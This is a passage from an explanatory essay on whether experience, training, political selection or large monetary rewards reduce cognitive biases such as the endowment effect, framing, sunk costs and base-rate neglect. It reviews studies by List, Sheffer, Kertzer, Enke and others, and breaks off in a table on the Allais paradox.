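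Plenty of practice doesn't guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein describe baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but still gave too much weight to how a player looked. They also claim that sufficiently talented people who have valid cues and good feedback will eventually develop skill. The scouts may not contradict this, since it can take years to find out whether a young player is any good, but their example shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether feedback is good enough.

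Inferring that a task is impossible from experts' failure at it also risks circular reasoning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. But the experts may instead have used poor methods. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence of how predictable the events were that is independent of the experts' failures.

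When cues are weak, a simple formula often works better than experienced judgment. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies comparing human judgments with mechanical rules, mainly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in about half of the studies and the humans in eight, with no difference in the rest. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the rules' advantage to consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different occasions. This inconsistency is random error rather than bias, so it would remain even if experience removed every bias.

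### Trading mugs, chocolate and sports cards

The best-known evidence that experience removes a bias comes from the economist John List's experiments at sports card trading shows. He studied the endowment effect by giving people one object and offering to exchange it for another of similar value.

Suppose 60% of participants prefer a mug to a chocolate bar, and the experimenter gives each person one of the two at random. If owning an object doesn't affect preferences, 40% of those with a mug and 60% of those with chocolate will trade. With equal groups, half of all participants should trade, whatever share prefers the mug. A trading rate well below 50% therefore indicates an endowment effect. When Jack Knetsch ran this experiment in 1989, 89% of the people who received a mug and 90% of those who received chocolate kept what they had.

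In List's 2003 study, about 45% of professional dealers traded one piece of sports memorabilia for another, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors. The dealers' rate was close to the 50% that standard economic theory predicts.

What card traders learn from experience seems to apply to everyday objects too. To test whether the dealers had simply known what sports memorabilia was worth, List used mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers don't trade for a living (*Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, 2004). Among the more than 375 people at the market who took part, inexperienced consumers showed the endowment effect, but the choices of people with a lot of trading experience were largely in line with standard theory.

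According to the working-paper version of List's study, the learning occurred mainly in selling. Experienced traders were more willing to give up what they owned. In another of List's experiments, more experienced people demanded about $17 less for an object than less experienced people did, but would pay only $2 to $4 more for it.

That pattern could mean that dealers had become less loss-averse, but there are other explanations. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which object one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself. For example, a visitor might prefer the other object but keep her own because she suspects a trick. They conjectured that uncertainty about trading matters more. In their laboratory experiment, people who had to give away their objects in a series of exchanges no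 longer showed reluctance to trade in a later test.

If they are right, experience may teach people that swapping is safe without changing how they feel about losses. This would also explain how card dealers could lose the endowment effect while the futures traders in Haigh and List's study showed more myopic loss aversion than students.

### Did the traders learn, or did the others leave?

Comparing veterans with novices can't establish that experience reduced a bias, because veterans aren't a random sample of former novices. People who don't mind parting with their possessions are more likely to become dealers, and dealers who can't bear to sell are likely to go out of business.

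Suppose that 100 people start trading, 60 with a bias and 40 without, and that none of them ever gains or loses the bias. Each year, 40% of the biased traders and 10% of the unbiased ones quit. After three years, about 13 biased and 29 unbiased traders remain. The share with the bias has fallen from 60% to 31% only because biased traders quit at a higher rate.

Amit Seru, Tyler Shumway and Noah Stoffman studied nine years of individual investors' trading records in *Learning by Trading* (2010). They measured returns and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Some investors improved with experience, while others discovered that they were bad at trading and quit. These departures accounted for a substantial part of the apparent learning, so researchers who ignore them will overestimate how quickly individuals improve.

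*The Market: Catalyst for Rationality and Filter of Irrationality* (2004), an earlier paper by List and Daniel Millimet, names both processes in its title. Which process was at work matters a great deal to an employer who hopes that ten years in a job will cure a bias, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the surviving traders are biased. If the improvement comes from selection, it will occur only where people with the bias leave, and a profession with secure jobs may keep them.

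List had tried to separate learning from selection statistically in his early studies, but the results depended on the assumptions in his models. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011), he therefore gave trading experience to only some people. At a show near Chicago in September 2007, he recruited 60 visitors who normally made no trades in a month and offered each a swap between two pieces of memorabilia. He then gave half of them cards and memorabilia worth about $25, which they could trade with dealers. Each trade also earned them a ticket in a lottery for $500. The hour when a visitor came to his table determined whether they received this package.

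List repeated the test with new objects in December, when he gave the same group another package, and again in February. The table shows how many people swapped their object each time.

| Group | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encouraged to trade | 4 of 30 (13%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Encouraged to trade | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |

The two groups started at about the same level, and very few people dropped out, so selection can't explain the gap of 34 percentage points in February. With so few participants, however, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 58 points. The experiment is good evidence that the programme increased trading, but its estimate of the size of the increase is imprecise.

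The reason trading increased is also uncertain. List acknowledges that people he had rewarded for trading over several months may have felt he wanted them to trade in the test too. Someone who swaps to please the experimenter looks the same in the data as someone who has lost the endowment effect. A third group that received the cards but no lottery tickets would have helped to separate these explanations.

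### How far does a skill carry over?

The card traders seemed to apply their skill to mugs and chocolate as well, but doctors in another experiment did not apply theirs outside medicine. According to *Expertise and bias*, Bornstein and colleagues (1999) gave medical experts and undergraduates decisions in which someone had already invested in one option. The experts showed no sunk-cost effect in medical decisions, but they did in non-medical ones, as did the students.

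The two results may differ because the groups had learned different things. Swapping a mug is much like swapping a card, so a dealer's habits apply directly. Doctors may have learned to choose the treatment that will help the patient most from now on, without learning the general rule that past costs are irrelevant. If that is right, a doctor who ignores sunk costs when treating patients could still keep investing in a failing medical practice.

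*Expertise and bias* also reports that experts do not generally have better working memory, attention or learning speed than other people. Their advantage is in the perception, memory and thinking directly related to their task. We should therefore expect experience to reduce a bias mainly on tasks that closely resemble the ones people have practised.

### Can a short course do the same?

A course could make up for missing feedback by teaching people about a bias and a technique to counter it. But people who have just taken the course know what the researchers are looking for, so they may do well on the test and then return to their old habits at work.

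In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave graduate students on professional courses a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. The students also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Some happened to have the training before the case and others after it. Those trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis.

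This is encouraging evidence that the training transfers, since nothing in the case reminded students of it. But the course timetable, rather than a random draw, determined who had the training first, and the case was a classroom exercise with no consequences for a real company.

Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) came closer to real work in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, a study of software architecture, which is the choice of a system's main components and how they connect. The main experiment had eight pairs of students and eight pairs of practitioners, and the members of each pair had worked on the same system. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour while the other took a break. The workshop taught people to list several solutions and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each.

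After another break, long enough for a meal, each person spent up to half an hour proposing improvements to the system while thinking aloud. Researchers who didn't know who had attended the workshop counted the statements that suggested anchoring, confirmation bias or optimism bias (overestimating the chance of a good outcome). People without the training averaged 10.5 such statements, and those with it averaged 6.3. The share of arguments classed as biased fell from about 50% to 23%. The reductions in anchoring and optimism bias were statistically significant, but the reduction in confirmation bias wasn't.

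Borowa and colleagues' data give only weak support for their conclusions that practitioners were more susceptible to bias than students and benefited more from the workshop. Without the workshop, practitioners averaged 15.8 instances of bias and students 5.3, but practitioners also made many more arguments, and about half of each group's arguments were biased. The workshop reduced instances of bias by 38% among practitioners and 45% among students, so students benefited slightly more in relative terms. Most of the practitioners' total reduction came from a single pair, in which the untrained practitioner had 50 instances and the trained one had 16.

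The measure of anchoring may also exaggerate the workshop's benefit. The researchers counted it as anchoring when someone favoured a solution without giving reasons or considering alternatives, and the workshop taught people to discuss drawbacks and alternatives. Some participants may therefore have learned to talk about their choices better without changing them. The experiment didn't test whether the trained participants' systems would have worked better.

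A test after a meal break also can't show how long the effect lasts. List's participants improved over about five months, but they received new encouragement to trade during that time, so his results don't show how much of the improvement remains once practice stops.

Even a lasting improvement in one person may not change what a team decides. In a pilot for the software experiment, participants discussed the system in pairs. One participant who had attended the workshop held back their opinions because their partner, who was their superior, dominated the conversation. Borowa and colleagues therefore suggest training everyone on a team, whatever their seniority.

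## Do politicians, diplomats and senior officials judge differently from the public?

Politicians rarely get feedback that removes a bias. A minister who extends a failing programme never sees what would have happened if she had closed it, and she may have changed jobs before the results arrive. But she has come through a selection process that most of her voters haven't, so she may have been less biased to begin with. Researchers have given the same tasks to elites and to the public. Both groups usually show the classic biases, but most elite samples have been too small to show whether the biases are equally large.

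### Legislators and the disease problem

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) made the most detailed of these comparisons in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. They gave four decision tasks to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who answered during interviews in 2014 and 2015, and to representative samples of citizens, who answered online. The detailed results are in the study's online appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

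In one task, 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens answered Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the outcomes were worded as gains, 41% of legislators and 36% of citizens chose the gamble. When they were worded as losses, 80% of legislators and 71% of citizens did. The change of wording therefore raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among legislators and 35 among citizens.

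These results show that legislators are not immune to framing, but they are much weaker evidence on whether legislators are more or less susceptible than other people. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a framing effect 10 points smaller among legislators to one nearly 20 points larger. In Israel, the share of legislators choosing the gamble rose from 53% to 69%, but only 29 took part, so the change is too uncertain to show that the wording had any effect there.

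### A disappointing loan programme

In the sunk-cost task, 382 legislators and 4,415 citizens read that the government had put $500 million into a small-business loan programme that was supposed to return the whole sum after five years. Depending on the version, it had returned $450 million or $300 million. The department now wanted another $100 million to extend the programme for a year, and its officials projected that the extension would recover both the shortfall and the new money.

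Overall, 84% of the legislators voted for the extension, compared with 71% of the citizens. Sheffer and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians are more likely than citizens to escalate their commitment when they face sunk costs. But the amount already lost made little difference, and legislators were, if anything, slightly less willing to continue when it was larger. In the corrected chart (the journal originally printed the wrong image), legislators' support was 86% with a shortfall of $50 million and 81% with one of $200 million, while citizens' support was 72% and 70%.

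Voting for the extension may not have been a mistake, either. If the officials' projection was right, another $100 million would bring back $150 million in one version and $300 million in the other, so someone who ignored the original $500 million should have voted yes in both. The 13-point gap shows that legislators were more willing than citizens to continue the programme, but they may have trusted the department's projections more. A version with no earlier spending would have helped to isolate the sunk-cost effect.

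Ideology explains little of the gap between legislators and citizens. Legislators who opposed government intervention in the economy supported the extension 81% of the time, and those who favoured intervention did so 87% of the time, compared with 71% for citizens.

### The status quo and the community centre

The status quo task was better designed to separate a bias from a preference. Participants chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they presented as the existing policy. Among the 377 legislators, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo and 34% chose it when it was the alternative. This 35-point difference compares with 28 points among the 4,375 citizens.

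Legislators and citizens both clearly showed status quo bias, but the evidence that legislators showed more of it is weak. Averaged over the two versions, 67% of legislators and 64% of citizens kept the existing plan, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Nearly all of the gap came from Canada, where 76% of legislators and 60% of citizens kept the plan. The Canadian sample was also politically unrepresentative, since 27 of the 46 members of the House of Commons interviewed in 2015 belonged to the left-wing New Democratic Party, which held only a third of the seats.

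The last task measured patience. Participants could build a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million, or wait two years for a larger sum. On average, legislators needed at least $14.3 million to wait and citizens needed $14.6 million, so the two groups were about equally patient.

These averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, such as choosing to wait for $12 million but not for $17 million. This removed about 30% of the legislators and half of the citizens. The legislators were considerably more consistent, although people may also answer more carefully in an interview than in an online survey.

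Legislators were older than citizens on average and more often male. Comparing them only with citizens of similar age and the same gender left most of the results about the same. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are as subject to these biases as other people, or more so. The framing and status quo tasks support the claim that politicians are as biased as others, but the claim that they are more biased depends mostly on the loan programme.

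### Aid officials, local politicians and climate negotiators

Senior officials may differ from elected politicians, because employers choose them for competence and often tell them to follow the evidence. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry. The officials' choices depended on whether outcomes were presented as losses or gains. The researchers were more struck by the officials' confirmation bias, which led them to interpret data in line with their ideological leanings.

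In a conference abstract, *The Biases of Policymakers*, Banuri and colleagues add that the officials were sensitive to sunk costs and more averse to risk when making policy decisions. The researchers adapted the classic problems to development work, which makes them more relevant to the officials' jobs but makes it harder to compare the size of the effects with those found in students.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found a similar effect of ideology among 954 Danish politicians (*The Role of Evidence in Politics*, 2019). Politicians misread evidence more often when it contradicted their prior attitudes. The researchers expected more evidence to weaken this effect, but it made prior attitudes matter more. A longer briefing may therefore fail to correct a politician who has misread a short one.

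At the Paris climate summit in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European business students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts. Showing the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range made the policymakers more responsive to the forecasts, but had no such effect on the students.

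The students' larger revisions aren't necessarily better. Negotiators are more likely than business students to know the climate models already, and someone who knows them has little reason to change her mind after seeing a summary. In the experiment, one format helped negotiators but made no difference to students, which is a good reason to test a chart on the people who will use it.

Some elite samples have come closer than students to the behavior that standard economic theory assumes. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that American policy elites were more patient than students and better at anticipating how others would respond in a series of moves. Neither trait protects a person from framing effects, so this finding doesn't conflict with the results for legislators.

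### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 26 studies that had run the same randomized experiment on a political elite and on either the public or a convenience sample such as students. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies gave 162 pairs of effects.

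For each pair, he subtracted the treatment's average effect on the others from its average effect on the elites and tested whether the result differed from zero. In Sheffer and colleagues' disease problem, for example, the framing effects of 39 and 35 points give a difference of 4. Comparing effects excludes any general difference between the groups, such as a greater willingness among politicians to take risks.

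Elites and the public differed significantly in how strongly they responded in 39 of the 162 pairs, or 24%. With so many tests, about eight would come out significant by chance even if the two groups always responded alike. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. That left 19 significant differences, or 12% of the pairs. He found no significant difference in the other 88%.

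### A re-analysis by Guntermann and Lenz

If a treatment has no effect on either elites or the public, its effect will be the same for both groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, examined how often this had happened.

Guntermann and Lenz read the studies and removed 23 of the 162 effects. Twelve came from an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces and measured people's views on issues that the piece they read hadn't discussed. The original researchers had included these as placebos, expecting no effect. Others measured non-political outcomes, such as what participants thought of a questionnaire. Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar effects within the same study, which made the estimates more precise and reduced the remaining 139 effects to 90. They also repeated the analysis for various subsets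 of the 90.

| Effects included | Significant differences | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 39 of 162 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
| After the 23 exclusions | 36 of 139 (26%) | 16 (12%) |
| After combining similar effects | 32 of 90 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Mentioned in the study's abstract | 15 of 43 (35%) | 9 (21%) |
| Not incidental to the study | 26 of 73 (36%) | 16 (22%) |
| Tested by the original researchers | 10 of 23 (43%) | 9 (39%) |
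| Not about an established psychological bias | 27 of 66 (41%) | 20 (30%) |
| With a check that the treatment registered | 6 of 13 (46%) | 6 (46%) |
| Elites took part in person | 14 of 52 (27%) | 10 (19%) |
| Significant effect on the public | 13 of 28 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Significant effect on elites | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 (63%) |
| More than 50 elite participants | 27 of 69 (39%) | 18 (26%) |

Combining similar effects raised the share of significant differences after correction from 12% to 23%, as we would expect if noise had been hiding some real differences. But most pairs still didn't differ significantly, and Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's finding holds after these changes.

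Guntermann and Lenz are more worried about how few of the treatments worked. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. The two groups' effects differed in 7% of cases where neither group responded significantly and in 63% of cases where both did. Guntermann and Lenz say we may not be able to conclude with confidence that elites and the public respond alike until researchers run more experiments with treatments that demonstrably work.

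The 63% is probably too high, though. In a small sample, an effect often reaches significance because chance has exaggerated it. Selecting the effects that were significant among elites therefore favours cases where their response was overstated, which makes the gap between them and the public look wider than it is.

The evidence that elites and the public judge similarly is better for the established biases, which are the most relevant effects here. The two groups differed significantly in 36% of all 90 effects, and in 41% when the established biases are excluded. By subtraction, 24 of the effects concerned established biases, and the groups differed significantly in 5 of those, or 21%, before any correction. In the disease problem, the wording had a very large effect on both groups, so failed treatments cannot explain their similar results.

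### Why small elite samples can't show equality

A study's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average power of political science studies is 11%, so a typical study would miss a real effect about nine times in ten. Detecting a difference between two groups' effects is even harder, because the estimated difference contains the chance error of both.

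Suppose that a framing effect is 0.4 standard deviations among citizens and half as large among legislators. Anyone interested in how politicians decide would want to know about a difference that big. If a researcher tests 500 citizens and 50 legislators in each version of the problem, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(2/500 + 2/50) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

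This standard error is slightly larger than the true difference of 0.2, so the researcher has only about a 16% chance of finding a significant result. Recruiting more citizens hardly helps, because nearly all the sampling error comes from the legislators. Even with unlimited citizens, she would need about 390 legislators in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 780 in total, more than the 650 members of Britain's House of Commons.

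In this example, a result of "no significant difference" is likely even though legislators are half as biased as citizens. To support a claim of equality, a researcher needs an interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. A few of the studies in Kertzer's collection were large and found differences close to zero, so they are good evidence of similarity for the treatments they tested. They also largely determine any average that gives more weight to precise studies, which is why Guntermann and Lenz's exclusions barely changed the weighted average difference. But they aren't evidence about treatments that researchers tested only on small samples.

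### Disagreements and misperceptions

Some of the largest differences in Kertzer's collection are in beliefs about politics, a subject the two groups have different experience with. Guntermann and Lenz cite a study by Steven Rosenzweig in which members of the public expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought that, if anything, supporting violence might help a candidate. In a 2006 study by Alex Mintz and colleagues, elites and the public made very different decisions about the same foreign-policy situation.

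On average, however, their opinions are fairly close. Kertzer also compared 5,741 American foreign-policy leaders with 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographics. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from who becomes a leader rather than from the effects of the job. Guntermann and Lenz compared participants who had received no treatment in the experiments and found a correlation of 0.87 on a wider range of subjects.

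In seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, foreign-policy elites consistently thought the American public was more isolationist than it was (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026, *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*). The surveys covered 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites' error is a bias in the strict sense because their beliefs can be checked against the public's own answers.

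Greater expertise may make such errors worse. *How to Represent*, a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment in which Swedish representatives were less able to voice the public's preferences in the policy areas they knew best. Its explanation is that expertise makes representatives overconfident, so they dismiss opinions they disagree with. An experiment in Switzerland found that encouraging legislators to hear from a more balanced range of voters could reduce their misperceptions.

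Elites also seem no more principled about power than the public. In five experiments with American local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. This is self-interest rather than an error of judgment, but it is another case where political selection made less difference than many people assume.

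### Staff, discussion and accountability

All these experiments test individuals, but governments rarely leave an important decision to one person. Officials draft options, colleagues argue about them, and journalists and voters may demand an explanation afterwards. Dercon (2016) cautions in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* that the biased answers staff gave in his own work with Banuri and Gauri don't mean that their organisations are biased. He also lists some pressures that can make organisations more biased, such as political narratives that officials have to support.

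The same team tested the effect of discussion on a small group of DFID staff, who answered the questions alone and then again in pairs. According to a World Bank brief, accuracy on the confirmation-bias task improved by 12% and the sunk-cost bias disappeared, but the framing effect hardly changed. The brief suggests that this is because the framing problem has no right answer. Colleagues who disagree about what a table of data shows can check it together, but they can't check a shared preference for saving 200 lives for certain.

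The staff always worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. A comparison group that answered alone both times would have shown whether it did. The pairs also didn't face many of the difficulties of real meetings, such as a minister who has already announced the answer.

Staff can correct a politician's error only if they have better information and use it. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter ran two field experiments inviting American legislators' staff to look at accurate survey data on constituents' views. According to PoliSciData's summary, 11% did so in one experiment and 2.3% in the other. Viewing the data didn't make their perceptions of constituents' views more accurate.

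Sheffer and colleagues varied accountability in their tasks. In some versions of the loan problem, the decision came a month before an election, with reporters asking how the legislator would vote. Support for the extension was 81% in these versions and 86% in the others. In the status quo task, 65% of legislators kept the existing plan under high accountability and 70% did under low accountability. Neither difference was significant, but the samples were too small to rule out that accountability reduced either figure by more than 10 points.

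The average may also hide effects that cancel out. Sheffer (2019), in *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias*, reanalysed the status quo task and found that greater accountability made female legislators more attached to the existing policy and male legislators less so. Citizens did not show this pattern. Only about 130 of the legislators were women, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

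An imagined press conference may be one of the less useful forms of accountability. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. Politicians before an election usually have to defend a position rather than the reasoning behind it, and they have a good idea of what their supporters want to hear. In 1994, Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountability could even strengthen people's preference for the status quo when a change would harm some people, as many policy changes do.

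## Do larger rewards make biases disappear?

Researchers can vary a cash reward much more precisely than the stakes a politician faces as an election approaches. Economists who expect large rewards to remove biases assume that people think harder when they have more to gain, and that thinking harder gives better answers. Experiments with very large rewards support the first assumption, but whether the second holds depends on the task.

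### Effort and skill

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared behaviour under no, low or high rewards for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Introducing a small reward made a difference more often than increasing an existing one. Higher pay often made answers less scattered, even when the average stayed the same. They add that higher pay alone had not eliminated violations of rationality in any replicated study.

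Their review was an informal count of studies they knew of and studies in four leading economics journals. A small experiment can easily miss a modest effect, so counting studies that found no effect probably understates how often pay helps.

To explain the mixed results, Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to economic production, with effort as the labour. "Cognitive capital" is the stock of methods a person can apply to a problem, such as a formula, a rule of thumb or a memory trick. The task determines which methods a good answer requires. Pay can increase effort within minutes, but people usually take days or years to build cognitive capital.

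An error is effort-limited if the person knows the right method and would succeed by taking more care, and skill-limited if they don't know the method. People who add up a long column of figures make mostly effort-limited errors, so paying them more should help. Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result may not reach the correct answer to the mammography problem, 7.8%, however long they work on it.

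In a 1992 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe showed people 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Some participants received a flat fee, and others also earned money for each check they remembered. Those who could earn extra worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When participants only had to recognise the checks on a list, the extra pay made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). Searching one's memory for longer can bring back more items but does little for recognition.

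Rewards also seem to reduce errors more among skilled people. In a 1990 study of judgment problems, a reward reduced the share of people making errors only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored highly on a test of perceptual skill, the share fell from 44% to 21%. This result comes from a subgroup of a single experiment, so it is only suggestive. It fits the finding that stronger financial incentives for accuracy reduced the gambler's fallacy among loan officers in India, who assess applications for a living.

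Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate from auction experiments that one session of experience moved bids towards the theoretical prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in the reward did.

### A month's income for a right answer

Earlier experiments on cognitive biases had mostly compared no pay with ordinary laboratory pay, because few researchers can afford to offer hundreds of people a month's income. Enke and colleagues made this affordable by working in Nairobi, where 1,236 university students took part in 2019. Each student first answered two questions on one bias with no reward for accuracy. They then answered two questions on a different bias, and one of those two answers would count for a bonus. The bonus for a correct answer was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings in others. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income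 of 12,000 shillings.

The researchers chose at random which sessions offered the large bonus, so they could compare the two bonuses fairly. Their comparison of either bonus with no bonus is less reliable, because the unpaid questions always came first.

The students worked on four kinds of problem:

- **Base rates.** Students answered the mammography problem and a similar one about car accidents. One was in percentages, and the other used counts of people or accidents and a diagram.
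- **Testing a rule.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Students chose which cards to turn over to check this. The answer is 8 and brown, but people often pick green, which can't disprove the claim. In an easier version with the same logic, students checked for under-age drinking in a bar.
- **The Cognitive Reflection Test.** These questions have an answer that is tempting but wrong. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
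- **Anchoring.** The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether they saw an anchor of about 20 or about 80. They then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

Students spent no longer on the questions with the small bonus than with no bonus. The large bonus increased their time by 39% compared with the small one, with increases ranging from 24% for anchoring to 52% for base rates with counts. The students evidently believed the money was real and tried harder to earn it.

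The table shows how much this helped. The last column gives the largest improvement within the 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Extra time per question with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 56 seconds | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 142 seconds | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
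| Base rates, counts | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Rule testing, cards | 52 seconds | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Rule testing, bar | 29 seconds | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Raising the bonus to a month's income produced a statistically significant improvement only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring task, the students' estimates moved by 49% of the difference between the anchors when the bonus was small and 51% when it was large. In the other tasks, about 40% to 90% of answers were still wrong with the large bonus.

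The confidence intervals rule out the possibility that large rewards make these biases disappear. Even if the true effect were at the top of its interval in every task, students would still get about a quarter of the bar problems wrong, and a larger share of the other problems. The intervals still allow for useful improvements. When the base-rate problem was stated in counts, the large bonus might have raised the share of correct answers from 25% to over 40%. Given the reported standard error, anchoring might have fallen from 49% to about 35%. The evidence that money makes little difference is much stronger for the two abstract problems.

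Enke and colleagues suggest that the large bonus made students rely less on intuition, which is enough to solve the bat-and-ball question. Anyone who checks the tempting answer will find that a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 together. A wrong answer to the mammography problem is harder to spot. In the percentage version, fewer students completely ignored the base rate with the large bonus than with the small one, but their answers were no closer to the right one on average. They seem to have realised that the base rate mattered without knowing how to use it.

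Some of the students may also have stopped thinking too soon. Each extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer. If the extra minute caused that increase, it was worth about 65 shillings with the large bonus, since each question had a one in two chance of counting. That is close to an hour's pay for someone earning 12,000 shillings a month full-time. Yet the average student spent only a few minutes on each question, and none used all 100 minutes available.

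Overconfidence may be the reason. The students rated their confidence in their base-rate answers at an average of 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of those answers were wrong. But even with ten more minutes, most of them would still have had the wrong answer if accuracy rose by one percentage point per minute.

### What researchers had predicted

Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who knew experimental economics to predict the results. They told the forecasters how well the Nairobi students had done without a bonus and offered $100 for the most accurate set of predictions.

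The forecasters correctly expected the biases to persist with the large bonus, but they overestimated its effect. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% in relative terms, and the large bonus by another 25%. The rise from 38% to 48% on the Cognitive Reflection Test is about what they expected from the large bonus on an average task. No other task clearly showed an improvement close to that size.

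Of the forecasters' predictions of performance, 56% fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. The forecasters did best on base-rate problems stated as counts, where 69% of predictions fell inside the interval, and worst on base-rate problems stated as percentages, where 24% did. So even people who run experiments commonly believe, at least in a mild form, that people will get the answer right if the stakes are large enough.

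### Preferences change more than judgments

The Nairobi questions have correct answers, but many other experiments ask people what they prefer, such as whether they would rather have a gamble or a guaranteed sum. If a person chooses differently when more money is involved, she may have different preferences about large sums rather than a weaker bias.

Stakes have clearer effects on choices between gambles. Camerer and Hogarth found that when real money changed which gambles people chose, it almost always made them more averse to risk. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became much more cautious as real prizes grew, but their choices hardly changed when the larger prizes were hypothetical.

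Larger sums also change how people respond to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down a small share of $10, since punishing a mean offer costs them only a dollar or two. Refusing the same share of several months' wages costs far more. When Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and others ran the game in India with very large sums (2011), players rejected low offers less often as the stakes rose, and almost never at the highest level. They may have found the offers just as unfair but been unwilling to give up that much money to punish the proposer.

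Preferences can also be inconsistent, and higher stakes don't necessarily fix that. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. Suppose a person chooses between 10,000 shillings for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 10,000, a 10% chance of 50,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of 10,000 and a 10% chance of 50,000.

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, each prize has a utility *u*, and people choose the option with the highest average utility. Preferring the certain 10,000 to the gamble means that

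u(10,000) > 0.89 u(10,000) + 0.10 u(50,000) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(10,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u(10,000) > 0.10 u(50,000) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring the 11% chance of 10,000 to the 10% chance of 50,000 gives the same inequality. A consistent person therefore takes the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, whatever her attitude to risk. Many people instead take the certain 10,000 in the first choice and the chance of 50,000 in the second, where neither option is certain.

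In *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024), Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues gave these choices to 955 students in Nairobi. The high stakes were the sums above, with a top prize worth four or five months' income, and the low stakes were one hundredth as large. Students playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing groups. If everyone followed expected utility theory, the same share would take the safer option in both choices, apart from chance differences.

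| Stakes | Took the safer option when it was certain | Took the safer option when it was an 11% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
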